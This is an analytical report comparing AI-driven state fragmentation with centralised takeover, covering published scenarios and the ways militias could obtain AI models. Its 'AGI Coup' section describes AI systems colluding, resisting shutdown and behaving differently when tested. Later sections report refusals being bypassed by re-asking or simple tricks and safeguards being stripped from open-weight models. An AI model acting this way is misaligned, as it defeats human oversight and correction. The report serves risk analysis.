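# State fragmentation with powerful AI, and how it compares with centralised takeover

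## What fragmentation and takeover mean

State fragmentation is a lasting loss of central control in which several rival actors inside a state's former territory each have the means to use force and rule people. These rivals, or "local actors", may be militias, criminal groups, companies, cities or regional governments, and whatever remains of the central government counts as one of them. In a centralised takeover, a small group of people using artificial intelligence (AI), or an AI system itself, seizes control of one or more states.

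Very capable AI could plausibly make either state fragmentation or centralised takeover more likely, as Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or beats the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government with such systems could watch and control its population far more closely than any government has before. But the state might lose its authority over people and groups outside government if the same systems spread quickly to them. Judging either claim requires some idea of what a state is and what it can lose.

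### What a state has to lose

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its aims, as a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Force is legitimate in this sense when people accept the ruler's right to command, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in the law, and whether or not the rule is good. The state can hold this monopoly even if others use force, provided they do so only as far as it permits. A private security firm fighting alongside the police therefore leaves the monopoly formally intact, while a gang that charges drivers a toll breaks it.

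Weber also explained that to keep this monopoly, rulers need a staff, whose obedience they secure with pay and honour, and the material means of war and administration. He argued that modern states arose as monarchs took those means from the people who had owned them privately. Fragmentation reverses this process, as commanders and towns regain their own guns and revenue. A takeover keeps the means under central control but changes who controls them.

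Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power that people conflate. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. A Roman emperor had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. He could have almost anyone killed, but only if the person was within reach. A modern democracy taxes wages at source and can enforce a decision almost anywhere in its territory within the day, but its leaders can't openly kill their opponents.

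State capacity, the term most political scientists now use, grew largely out of Mann's infrastructural power. It means a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce law and defend its territory. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide it into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. They leave out despotic power because how much a state can do is separate from who controls it. The three capacities support each other. To collect a tax, a government needs records of who owes it, agents who don't pocket the money and enough force to deter refusal. A government that loses one capacity will therefore probably find the others harder to keep.

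### The narrow corridor

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson plot the power of the state against the power of society. They call the state Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. Their lecture slides, *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, give the Tiv of Nigeria as an example of an absent Leviathan, a state that is missing or too weak to keep order. The Tiv used accusations of witchcraft to bring down men who had gathered too much power. China is their example of a despotic Leviathan, a state too strong for society to restrain. They place the United States and Britain in a narrow corridor between the two, where state and society are strong enough to check each other and both keep growing.

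In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turned the picture into a formal model. An elite invests in state capacity while society invests in its ability to organise. The two then contest power, partly by chance, and the winner sets policy and allocates resources. Building capacity becomes easier past a certain threshold, so early leads tend to widen. The model settles into one of three long-run outcomes: a despotic state, a weak state, or an "inclusive" one in which both sides are strong. State capacity is highest in the inclusive case, because an elite that already dominates has little reason to build more.

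In the model, the same change can have opposite effects in different countries. An increase in state power can move a weak state into the corridor, or push a balanced one out of it into despotism. Knowing whether AI will strengthen or weaken governments is therefore not enough to predict despotism or collapse, because the outcome also depends on where a country starts.

The corridor describes the weakening of a centre well, but it describes what replaces it rather badly. Acemoglu and Robinson use "society" to mean people outside the elite, whose strength comes from mobilisation from below and from norms against hierarchy. A militia commander doesn't fit that definition because he is a ruler with subjects. A fragmented country has several such rulers, unlike the Tiv, who resisted having any. The corridor is also an imperfect guide to takeover, because an elected government can drift into despotism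 without any seizure of power, and a seizure could begin outside the state, for instance in a company.

### Four degrees of fragmentation

The mildest degree of fragmentation is a lost periphery, where the central government rules most of the country but another force rules an outlying region. The Nuba Mountains of southern Sudan are an example. According to The National's *Sudan's Dagalo orders creation of 'new national army'* (2026), the Sudan People's Liberation Army has fought government forces for decades and controls much of the surrounding Kordofan region. The conflict began long before Sudan's present civil war.

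In parallel rule, two authorities make demands on the same people in the same place. Martissant, a district of the Haitian capital Port-au-Prince, is on the main road to the south of the country. Gangs have held it since 2021 and charge tolls or fire on traffic, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Launches Offensive to Retake Key Road* (2026). Police and soldiers began an offensive to retake it on 19 November 2026. The example is imperfect because the gangs held the district itself. The two authorities overlapped in their demands on travellers, who paid the gangs on one stretch of road and answered to the government elsewhere.

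Partition means that two or more governments each run their own part of the country. Sudan has been partitioned since war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The army holds the capital, Khartoum, and the north, east and centre. The RSF holds Darfur in the west and runs a government from the city of Nyala. The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (2026) reports that the United Nations, the African Union and three other bodies that mediate jointly have refused to recognise that government, but the RSF rules Nyala without their recognition. Partition need not be permanent. Arab News' *Are defections, battlefield losses beginning to unravel Sudan's RSF?* describes RSF commanders changing sides and the army pushing west.

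The most extreme degree of fragmentation is collapse of the centre, where no government can rule even the capital. Haiti is the nearest current case. It has held no elections since 2016, and in March 2026 the UN human rights office said that one in four Haitians lived under gang control, according to Africanews' *Haitian PM says gang suppression force is making an impact in Port-Au-Prince* (2026). Accounts differ on who controls the capital. Police claimed in April to control 72% of it, but in December Africanews' *Salvadoran forces in Haiti secure critical infrastructure from gangs* (2026) reported that armed groups still controlled most of the city. Haiti also has a prime minister, a police force and a small army, so its centre survives, though with a lot of foreign help.

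Two of the four examples come from Haiti and two from Sudan. This is because the degrees describe an area at a given time, so one country can show several of them at once.

### Opposites only at a stated level

Fragmentation has divided power across Sudan as a whole, but power inside RSF territory is concentrated in one man. In November 2026 the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, dissolved the civil administrations in most of Darfur and then appointed six state governors by decree, as The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Names 6 State Governors* (2026) reports. He chairs both the presidential council and the security council of the government he set up. Sudan's division does little to protect a resident of Nyala from his decrees.

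allAfrica's *Mapping the Armed Actors in the Sudan Conflict* counts about 150 militias in the war and describes both main armies as shifting coalitions. Dagalo can name a governor by decree, but the armed groups in that governor's state may not all obey.

Two governments can arm against each other, or fight, while each keeps its monopoly of force at home. This is rivalry between intact states, not state fragmentation. A forecast that "power will be spread among many actors" could mean either this rivalry or militias in every province, which are very different outcomes.

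When a human group takes over a state, the state stays whole but different people command it. This happened without AI in Sudan in 2021, when Dagalo and the army chief, Abdel Fattah Al Burhan, together overthrew a civilian-led government in a coup. The state stayed whole until the two generals fell out, and the war that followed divided the country. A scenario can therefore include one outcome followed by the other, and anyone assessing it should ask which one it ends with.

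In Weber's account, a ruler depends on a staff whose members can refuse an order. A group attempting a coup would need fewer willing people if AI systems did much of the staff's work. Bullock and colleagues mention AI-assisted coups as one danger of the coordination that such systems could make possible.

In a takeover by an AI system, no person or group can overrule the system, replace it or switch it off, even if ministers remain in office. A junta that can still shut down its AI has itself taken over, but if it can't, the system has taken over, even if the junta believes otherwise. If an AI system ruled one of several rival provinces, the country would be fragmented and that province would be under AI control.

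### A test for classifying a scenario

Four questions distinguish most cases: who holds force, over what area, who can remove them, and whether a central authority still works. The answers differ by outcome roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Who holds force | Over what area | Who can remove them | Does a centre still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost periphery | The government and a regional rival | Separate areas, the rival's at the edge | Different people in each area | Yes, outside the lost region |
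| Parallel rule | The government and a local actor | The same streets or roads | Neither can expel the other for now | Yes, but people also obey someone else |
| Partition | Two or more governments | Separate large areas | Each ruler's own camp, or a rival army | One in each part, none for the whole |
| Collapse of the centre | Many local actors | Small areas, including parts of the capital | Whoever is stronger locally | No, or barely |
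| Rivalry between intact states | Each government | Its own country | Each country's own institutions | Yes, in every country |
| Takeover by a human group | The group | A whole state or several | Nobody outside the group | Yes, under new command |
| Takeover by an AI system | The system, through machines or people who obey it | A whole state or several | No human | Yes, perhaps with the old officials in place |

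Suppose a company runs a port city with its own guards and drones. If the guards disband when a national court orders them to, the company has been using force with the state's permission and nothing has fragmented. If the guards ignore the court for years while the rest of the country carries on as usual, the city is a lost periphery. If the city's people must obey both the company and the national police, the city is under parallel rule. A week of defiance wouldn't count as fragmentation, because fragmentation has to last.

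The side that holds force is the one that can enforce its orders on a particular street, day after day, and a headcount doesn't show which side that is. In Haiti, the police have about 13,000 officers, the army 1,400 soldiers and the UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force 2,181 members, according to ABC Color's *Cinco fuerzas nacionales y extranjeras enfrentan a las bandas armadas en Haití* (2026). Africanews reports that El Salvador has sent another 2,500 troops, which brings the total to about 19,000. Viv Ansanm, the main gang coalition, has an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 members, of whom only about 3,000 are heavily armed. The government's side has far more trained people but still doesn't control the capital.

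### An invented country

Real cases are too complicated for simple arithmetic, so the worked examples from here on use an invented country. Its government spends $10 billion a year on security, which covers the army, police, border guards and intelligence services. A regional armed movement opposes the government and spends $100 million a year. The government outspends the movement by 100 to 1, and the movement accounts for about 1% of the two budgets combined.

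At first, the movement can hide and raid in its home region, but it governs no town. The central government collects taxes and runs courts everywhere. Judged by the four questions, the country has an insurgency but has not fragmented.

The ratio of 100 to 1 somewhat overstates the government's advantage, because the government, unlike the movement, has to spend across the whole country. If a twentieth of the government's budget goes to the contested region, it has $500 million there against the movement's $100 million, or 5 to 1. The government could move more money in, but that would leave the rest of the country less protected. All these figures are for the country before powerful AI changes what either side can buy.

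## What the published scenarios assume

Writers who think AI could break up a state, or hand it to new rulers, have mostly made their case through scenarios, or stories about possible futures. Readers can't yet check these stories against events, but they can already check some of the assumptions about AI and governments that each one depends on.

### How to take a scenario apart

In 1993, James Dewar and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out a method for this called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan or scenario, look for those that could fail, and choose signposts, events that would warn them of a failure.

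In the invented country, the government outspends the movement by 5 to 1 in the contested region. It would lose that advantage if the movement could strike anywhere, because it would have to move money out of the region to protect the rest of the country. Its plan therefore assumes that the movement can't strike far outside the region. A first attack on the capital would be a sign that this assumption is failing.

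A reader can apply the method to a scenario by reversing one assumption, leaving the others unchanged and seeing whether the ending still follows. If it doesn't, the ending depends on that assumption. The reader can then ask what observation would show the assumption to be false. If no observation could count against a scenario, it may still be worth reading, but evidence can't make it more or less believable.

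### When anyone can have AGI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drew on assumption-based planning for RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and they assume that it is possible and would transform the world. Their eight scenarios differ in whether several actors race to develop AGI or a single actor leads, and in who gains power from it: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody, because development stops.

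The report's eight scenarios began as drafts based on the existing literature and were revised after interviews about them with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The report selects scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and it warns readers not to treat them as predictions. The interviewers asked which outcome seemed most likely, but they were asking about the drafts, and the report summarises the themes of the answers without counting them, so readers cannot derive probabilities from it.

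*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes four scenarios that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the American government, China or an international consortium. No state breaks up in any of them, although Pavel and colleagues already expected the ability to build powerful AI applications to spread widely. The 2025 report includes a separate scenario for that spread.

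In the scenario "The Wild Frontier", governments fail to control both the chips that AGI requires and the models themselves. Export controls on chips don't work and new producers catch up, while models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them or they are cheap to build. Many governments, companies and private groups soon have AGI, and the less cautious among them build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in every field. People give these systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some of the systems malfunction and damage infrastructure. Governments run short of resources as they face hostile states, criminals and radicals who all have the new technology, and power passes to a wider set of actors.

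This ending rests on at least six assumptions:

- AGI is possible and transforms the world.
- AGI is cheap and easy to build and run, so the leaders can't stay far ahead.
- Governments can't restrict the supply of chips or the spread of models.
- Many actors use AGI to disrupt society, and they do so at the same time.
- Many of the systems are badly tested and go wrong.
- Attackers gain more from AGI than defenders do.

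Pavel and colleagues state all of these assumptions except the last. The scenario depends on that one because governments also have AGI and could use it to protect themselves.

Even if the systems never malfunctioned, criminals and radicals would still have AGI, and a reliable tool would probably make them more dangerous. Even successful export controls on chips would make little difference if AGI can run on a few ordinary chips. The same report describes how the scenario changes completely if AGI stays expensive.

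In "Cold War 2", several actors could in principle develop AGI, but doing so takes as much money, power and hardware as when Pavel and colleagues were writing, so only large companies and states can afford it. The United States and China end up with roughly equal systems and crowd out everyone else. They fill their armed forces with autonomous drones and submarines, and try to lock other countries into using their AI. The main danger is a war between them. Under the four questions for classifying a scenario, this is rivalry between intact states. Pavel and colleagues class development as decentralised in both stories, so a forecast of "decentralised AI" doesn't imply fragmentation without an estimate of what AI will cost.

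Some made-up prices show why. If developing an AGI costs $20 billion, that is two years of the invented government's whole security budget and 200 years of the movement's. Neither can build one, so both depend on what foreign governments and companies will supply, and those suppliers are more likely to sell to a recognised government. If it costs $10 million instead, the movement goes from having no AGI to having one by spending a tenth of one year's budget, even though the government still outspends it 100 to 1.

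Theft or publication could have the same effect as a low price, because a group that copies a finished model only has to pay to run it. "The Wild Frontier" therefore depends on actors without large budgets being able to obtain and run models about as good as the best, even if those models are expensive to develop. A long capability lag would count against the scenario. The lag is the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) reaching some level of performance and an actor without access to such models reaching it. If the lag lasted years, and governments used that time to fix the weaknesses the best models had found, the scenario would fail even though everyone got AGI eventually. A militia running a model as good as its government's best would be evidence for the scenario.

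Another of RAND's eight scenarios, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", tests the unstated assumption about attackers and defenders. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but defence keeps pace with attack, and wide access helps ordinary organisations resist cyberattacks. The United States comes out stronger. The United States and its allies also restrict chips, so the effect of good defences on the better outcome cannot be separated from the effect of those restrictions. The scenario still describes one way existing states could survive when many actors have AGI.

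Even if all six assumptions hold, "The Wild Frontier" doesn't quite reach fragmentation. Governments are weaker at the end, but nobody has taken territory from them. Pavel and colleagues don't say who controls the use of force, over what area, or who could remove them. A hacker who can shut down a port can't necessarily collect its customs duties. Using the story as a fragmentation scenario therefore requires a seventh assumption, that local actors turn their new abilities into lasting rule over people.

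### When nobody can control the AI

RAND's takeover scenario, "The AGI Coup", begins with a few rich companies racing to build AGI. They use AI to speed up their research, and the resulting systems are clearly superhuman. Companies and armed forces hand these systems more and more of their important work, since those that hesitate fall behind. The systems are poorly trained and safeguarded, and they coordinate with one another in pursuit of their own goals. They become so essential that people who notice the misbehaviour can't switch them off.

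Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions for this scenario: capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, human oversight fails to stop them, the systems collude, and together they can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems learn goals their developers didn't intend, and early work suggesting that language models might collude, though on a far smaller scale than the scenario requires. They don't try to explain how AI systems would overthrow governments.

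The deciding assumption is that people lose the ability to correct the AI or turn it off, because the ending could not happen if they kept it. Collusion doesn't decide the outcome, since Pavel and colleagues also describe a route in which people voluntarily give AI systems authority over one function after another because it is more efficient. The small number of companies building AGI also matters little, since the many developers in "The Wild Frontier" produce dangerous systems too.

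This assumption is hard to refute, because a system that accepted shutdown in every test might have done so either because it was safe or because it had worked out that it was being tested. Better evidence would come from methods that let developers inspect a system's goals directly, or from systems that stayed obedient when they had a real opportunity to escape control.

None of the eight scenarios features a small group of people using AI to seize a state. In "Authoritarian Advantage", the Chinese government gains power, but it already rules the country. "Silicon Blackmail", from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closer because a handful of companies control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them.

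### When governments react, and when they don't

That ending is one of ten that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote for the centre. *Advanced AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, and the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many actors develop the best systems. The centre says in its web version, *The future of AI*, that it chose the scenarios partly for plausibility and partly to provoke thought.

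One ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", sounds like fragmentation. In mid-2027 a leading company builds an AI agent that works reliably on long tasks. Four months later a competitor matches it with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The competitor adds safeguards meant to stop people retraining the model for harmful uses, but in December researchers break them without making the model less capable. Uncensored copies spread, and hackers use them to overwhelm small companies, shops, delivery networks and city governments.

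In response, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Small companies have to buy protection from AI companies that keep their models private. By the end, the mayhem has led to more central control, with several governments gaining powers and none losing territory.

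In the story's baseline, AI progress levels off and investment dries up by late 2026. In reality, models have kept improving quickly and companies are still building larger data centres. This error barely affects the ending, because the plateau in the story ends in 2027 anyway. The ending depends mainly on the assumption that people can remove the safeguards from a published model, and that nobody can then recall it. A powerful open-weight model whose safeguards survived years of determined attack would be evidence against that assumption.

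*AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a scenario in which the government barely reacts. Hammond later wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* with Bullock and Krier. In the opening essay of the 2023 series, he compares AI to cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls. Society could respond by changing its customs, building better walls or regulating the glasses. He thinks AI leaves liberal democracy a narrow path between a surveillance state that restores order and the collapse of institutions that fail to adapt.

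Hammond's storyline runs from 2024 to about 2045 and takes place mostly in the United States:

- Up to 2027, AI-made content fills the internet, and malicious AI programs escape onto it. Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications infrastructure.
- From 2028 to 2031, AI reaches human level on most tasks. Office workers lose jobs, and Congress produces proposals that go nowhere.
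- From 2032 to 2035, federal agencies lose track of the economy. Tax revenue falls and lawsuits swamp the courts, so companies turn to private arbitration with AI judges.
- From 2036 to 2039, cheap robots arrive. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, and the federal government contracts out most of what it does.
- After 2040, cities reorganise themselves as company towns with checkpoints. Militias and drug cartels threaten the countryside, and the army deals mostly with threats inside the country.

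By the end, America would be a failed state except for what Hammond calls an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions". This is the only one of these AI storylines that reaches fragmentation, or something close to it. But the arrangement is unstable. Elsewhere, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. In California, engineers in a rich free city finish training a superintelligence, and no authority is left that could stop them from turning it on. Hammond ends there to show that the order of events matters, because a country could lose its institutions just before it needs them most.

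Hammond calls this "informed speculation" about what happens if the US government "evolves minimally or not at all". His ending depends on that assumption. In his story, high-trust countries with ministerial government reform their civil services in the 2030s, and some countries emerge as open societies with strong digital governments. They have the same technology as the United States, but their governments use it differently, so even very cheap AI wouldn't produce his ending in a country that adapted. Another reason he expects liberal governments to weaken is that AI would spread faster through private organisations than through the state.

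If a large, slow-moving democracy used AI widely and still collected its taxes and cleared its court cases, that would be evidence against the outcome Hammond treats as the default. His scenario is easier to test than RAND's because it includes dates. If federal revenue is healthy in 2035, at least his timing was wrong.

### Both outcomes together

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expects power to concentrate and fragment at the same time, according to a summary of his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) on the blog survival8 (2026). In the summary, his example of concentration is the British East India Company.

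In an article for PoliticsHome, Suleyman predicted that the "cost" of power would fall faster than ever before over the next couple of decades and threaten the foundations of the nation state. Only governments and the rich could afford a steam-powered factory or an aircraft carrier, he explains in the Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, but "everyone gets access" to AI as it becomes radically cheaper. According to SuperSummary's study guide *The Coming Wave*, he thinks states depend on a bargain in which citizens accept central control of force in return for peace and prosperity. If the state can no longer keep the peace, citizens have less reason to accept that bargain. Suleyman still regards a stronger nation state as the best hope of containing the technology, according to a review from NDU Press (2025).

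Like "The Wild Frontier", the part of this thesis about fragmentation depends mainly on the assumption that everyone has cheap access to AI. That assumption doesn't explain how a few companies could become as powerful as states. For that to happen, they must gain much more than everyone else from the same fall in cost, for instance because they own the most computing hardware.

The thesis is also hard to refute. Almost any future would seem to confirm it, since the growth of companies counts as concentration and the growth of militias counts as fragmentation. Forecasters can reduce this problem by specifying where each effect will occur. For example, the forecast that companies will dominate the world market for AI while weak states lose their outlying regions could turn out to be false.

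### Two older forecasts

The idea that states might give way to a more medieval order is much older than modern AI. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, considered it in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). In medieval Western Europe, no ruler was supreme over a territory and its people. A king shared authority with his vassals below him and with the Pope and, in some places, the Holy Roman Emperor above him. Bull asked whether a modern, secular version of this arrangement, which he called a new medievalism, could replace the system of sovereign states.

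Bull presented this as a possibility and didn't think the evidence showed that it had arrived. He saw some attraction in it, since overlapping loyalties might hold people together without a world government, but he expected more constant violence than under sovereign states. His idea depends on authorities overlapping so much that none of them is supreme. A country that splits into two sovereign states doesn't meet that condition, because each new state is supreme in its own territory. In this report's terms, Bull's idea is therefore much closer to parallel rule than to partition.

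Later writers have used "neomedieval" more loosely than Bull did. Pavel and colleagues showed their interviewees draft scenarios that included a "neomedieval" world in which private groups use AGI and states weaken. They meant disorder in general, which can occur without the overlapping authorities Bull described.

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg made a bolder forecast, that large nation states would break into smaller units. They argued that the size of governments depends on how much can be gained through violence. Factories and mines can't move, so an industrial state could tax them by threatening force. Information technology would let the rich keep their wealth as encrypted digital money, out of any government's reach. Governments would then lose their revenue and have to compete for residents as businesses compete for customers.

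Some of these predictions were right. Bitcoin, a digital currency that no government issues, appeared in 2009. Many people now work for employers in other countries, and governments compete for wealthy residents with low taxes and special visas. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also expected a nationalist reaction from people who lost out.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg foresaw the technology rather well but were wrong about its most important result. Tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged about a third of national output in 1997 and still does. Their prediction depended on wealth moving beyond the reach of tax collectors, and most wealth so far has not. People still live somewhere, own houses and draw salaries from companies that report to the tax office. Digital money has also proved easier to trace than they expected. In 2022 the US Justice Department seized bitcoin worth about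 $3.6 billion after following the transactions on the currency's public ledger. Davidson and Rees-Mogg underestimated how governments would respond to the technology, which is a reason to be careful with Hammond's default as well.

### A vivid story isn't a probable one

Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That warning is a good reason to write scenarios about strange futures. But readers can also treat a story as likely just because it is detailed and easy to imagine.

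In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that professional forecasters can judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. This can't be right, because the break in relations happens in every future where both events happen. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

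The same arithmetic applies to "The Wild Frontier". If each of its six assumptions has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Adding a seventh assumption at 70%, that local actors go on to rule territory, lowers this to about 8%. The true figure could be higher because the assumptions are related. If AGI is cheap, for example, controls on it are more likely to fail. But the scenario can't be more probable than its least probable assumption.

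The table sets out the scenarios by what they assume. Having eight rows doesn't make each of them a one-in-eight chance.

| Scenario | Trigger | Who gains | Who loses | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wild Frontier | Chips and models spread beyond control | Companies, criminals, radicals and other private groups | Governments, including the United States and its adversaries | Actors without large budgets can obtain and run AGI about as good as the best |
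| Cold War 2 | The United States and China race to equal AGI | Those two governments and their large companies | Smaller competitors, and everyone if war breaks out | AGI stays expensive |
| The AGI Coup | Companies and armed forces hand over vital work to unsafe AGI | The AI systems | Nearly all humans | People lose the ability to correct AI or switch it off |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Researchers break the safeguards on an open-weight model | Hackers at first, then governments and companies with private models | Small companies, city governments and the public | People can strip the safeguards from a published model |
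| AI and Leviathan | AI spreads faster than the US government adapts | Private cities, AI companies and well-governed states | The US federal government and rural residents | The US government changes little or not at all |
| The Coming Wave | The cost of power falls sharply | Very large companies and small groups, both at once | Nation states that can't keep their bargain with citizens | Everyone gets access, but some gain far more from it |
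| New medievalism | Authority spreads above and below the state | Regional bodies, local authorities and private organisations | Sovereign governments | Authorities overlap until none is supreme |
| The Sovereign Individual | Wealth moves into encrypted digital form | Rich, mobile people and small jurisdictions | Large welfare states and those who depend on them | Governments can't tax digital wealth |

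## Whether local actors could obtain and run powerful AI

A militia or breakaway region could try to get the kind of AI "The Wild Frontier" assumes by downloading a published model, paying to use someone else's, stealing one, accepting one from a foreign government or training its own. These routes differ mainly in who can stop the group and how late they can still do so.

### Five ways to get a model

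Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest way for a local group to obtain powerful AI. The group needs suitable chips, someone who can set the model up, and an internet connection for long enough to copy the files. The Chinese developer Z.ai lets anyone use its GLM-5.2 model free of charge, even commercially, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A developer can withhold a model, and its government can forbid publication, but once the model is published, neither can recall it or keep its safeguards in place, as in "Decentralised Mayhem". The developer can't monitor or ban users either, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. When one open-weight model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by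 asking again.

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The group needs a connection, a way to pay and an account under a name the provider will accept, perhaps a front company's. The provider can close the account, and the government can cut the connection. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 costs $46 at the developer's listed prices. At that price, the invented country's movement could pay for about 22,000 of them with 1% of its yearly budget.

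Providers can also refuse dangerous requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 does this. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing. A group that one provider bans can also look for another company hosting the same open-weight model.

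To steal a model, a local group needs a way into the developer's systems or an employee willing to help. It then needs enough chips to run what may be a very large model. The developer can prevent the theft but can't undo it. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The leaker had access, and breaking into a well-guarded company would be much harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from "rogue actors", as they do with other sensitive information.

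A foreign patron could give the group a model and chips, or let it use models in the patron's own data centres. Remote access is easier to provide, and the patron can end it at any time. The government under attack can intercept shipments, block connections or put pressure on the patron. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that networks of proxy forces have taken decades of training, equipment and funding to build. They think AI could shorten this, but they have little confidence in that judgement because there is no precedent.

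Almost no local actor could train a competitive model from scratch. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the movement has 100 kilowatts of power for computing, about as much as 80 American homes use, and the government has 10 megawatts. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and performs 4×10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, the movement can run about 70 chips and the government about 7,000. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ calculations to train. That would take the movement more than six years and the government less than four weeks. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6×10²⁵, which would take the movement more than 70 years and the government about nine months. These times leave out failed attempts, and the movement would also need data and researchers. Anyone who controls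 the supply of chips can prevent a group from training a model from scratch, but the group can adapt a published one with far less computing.

### How far behind the best models

Most local actors would use open-weight models, so their capability lag depends largely on how far those models trail the best closed ones, whose weights developers keep private. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at four months on average. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright.

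AISI tested only cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns against using these results to infer the lag in other capabilities, so they don't show how far behind a militia would be in planning its supplies, for example.

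Two newer estimates of the lag are somewhat higher. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the performance of closed models from six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built furniture.

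| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
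| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows don't form a trend, because the tests and methods differ. The real gap may be larger than Epoch AI's general figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that companies keep some of their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months.

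The gap also depends on how hard the work is. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, on Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws, but completed only 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour test of building attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals found a smaller difference in November. An open-weight DeepSeek model reached 73% of the goals in simulated break-ins, and a restricted OpenAI model reached 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network to another's. There the DeepSeek model reached 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model reached 27.

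A lag in months is hard to interpret until it is converted into a difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, an actor *m* months behind the frontier can complete tasks 2^(−*m*/4.7) times as long as a frontier model can. That is about 55% of the frontier length for a four-month lag and about 36% for a seven-month lag. If the government's frontier model can do ten hours of expert work unaided, the movement's model can do between 3.6 and 5.5 hours.

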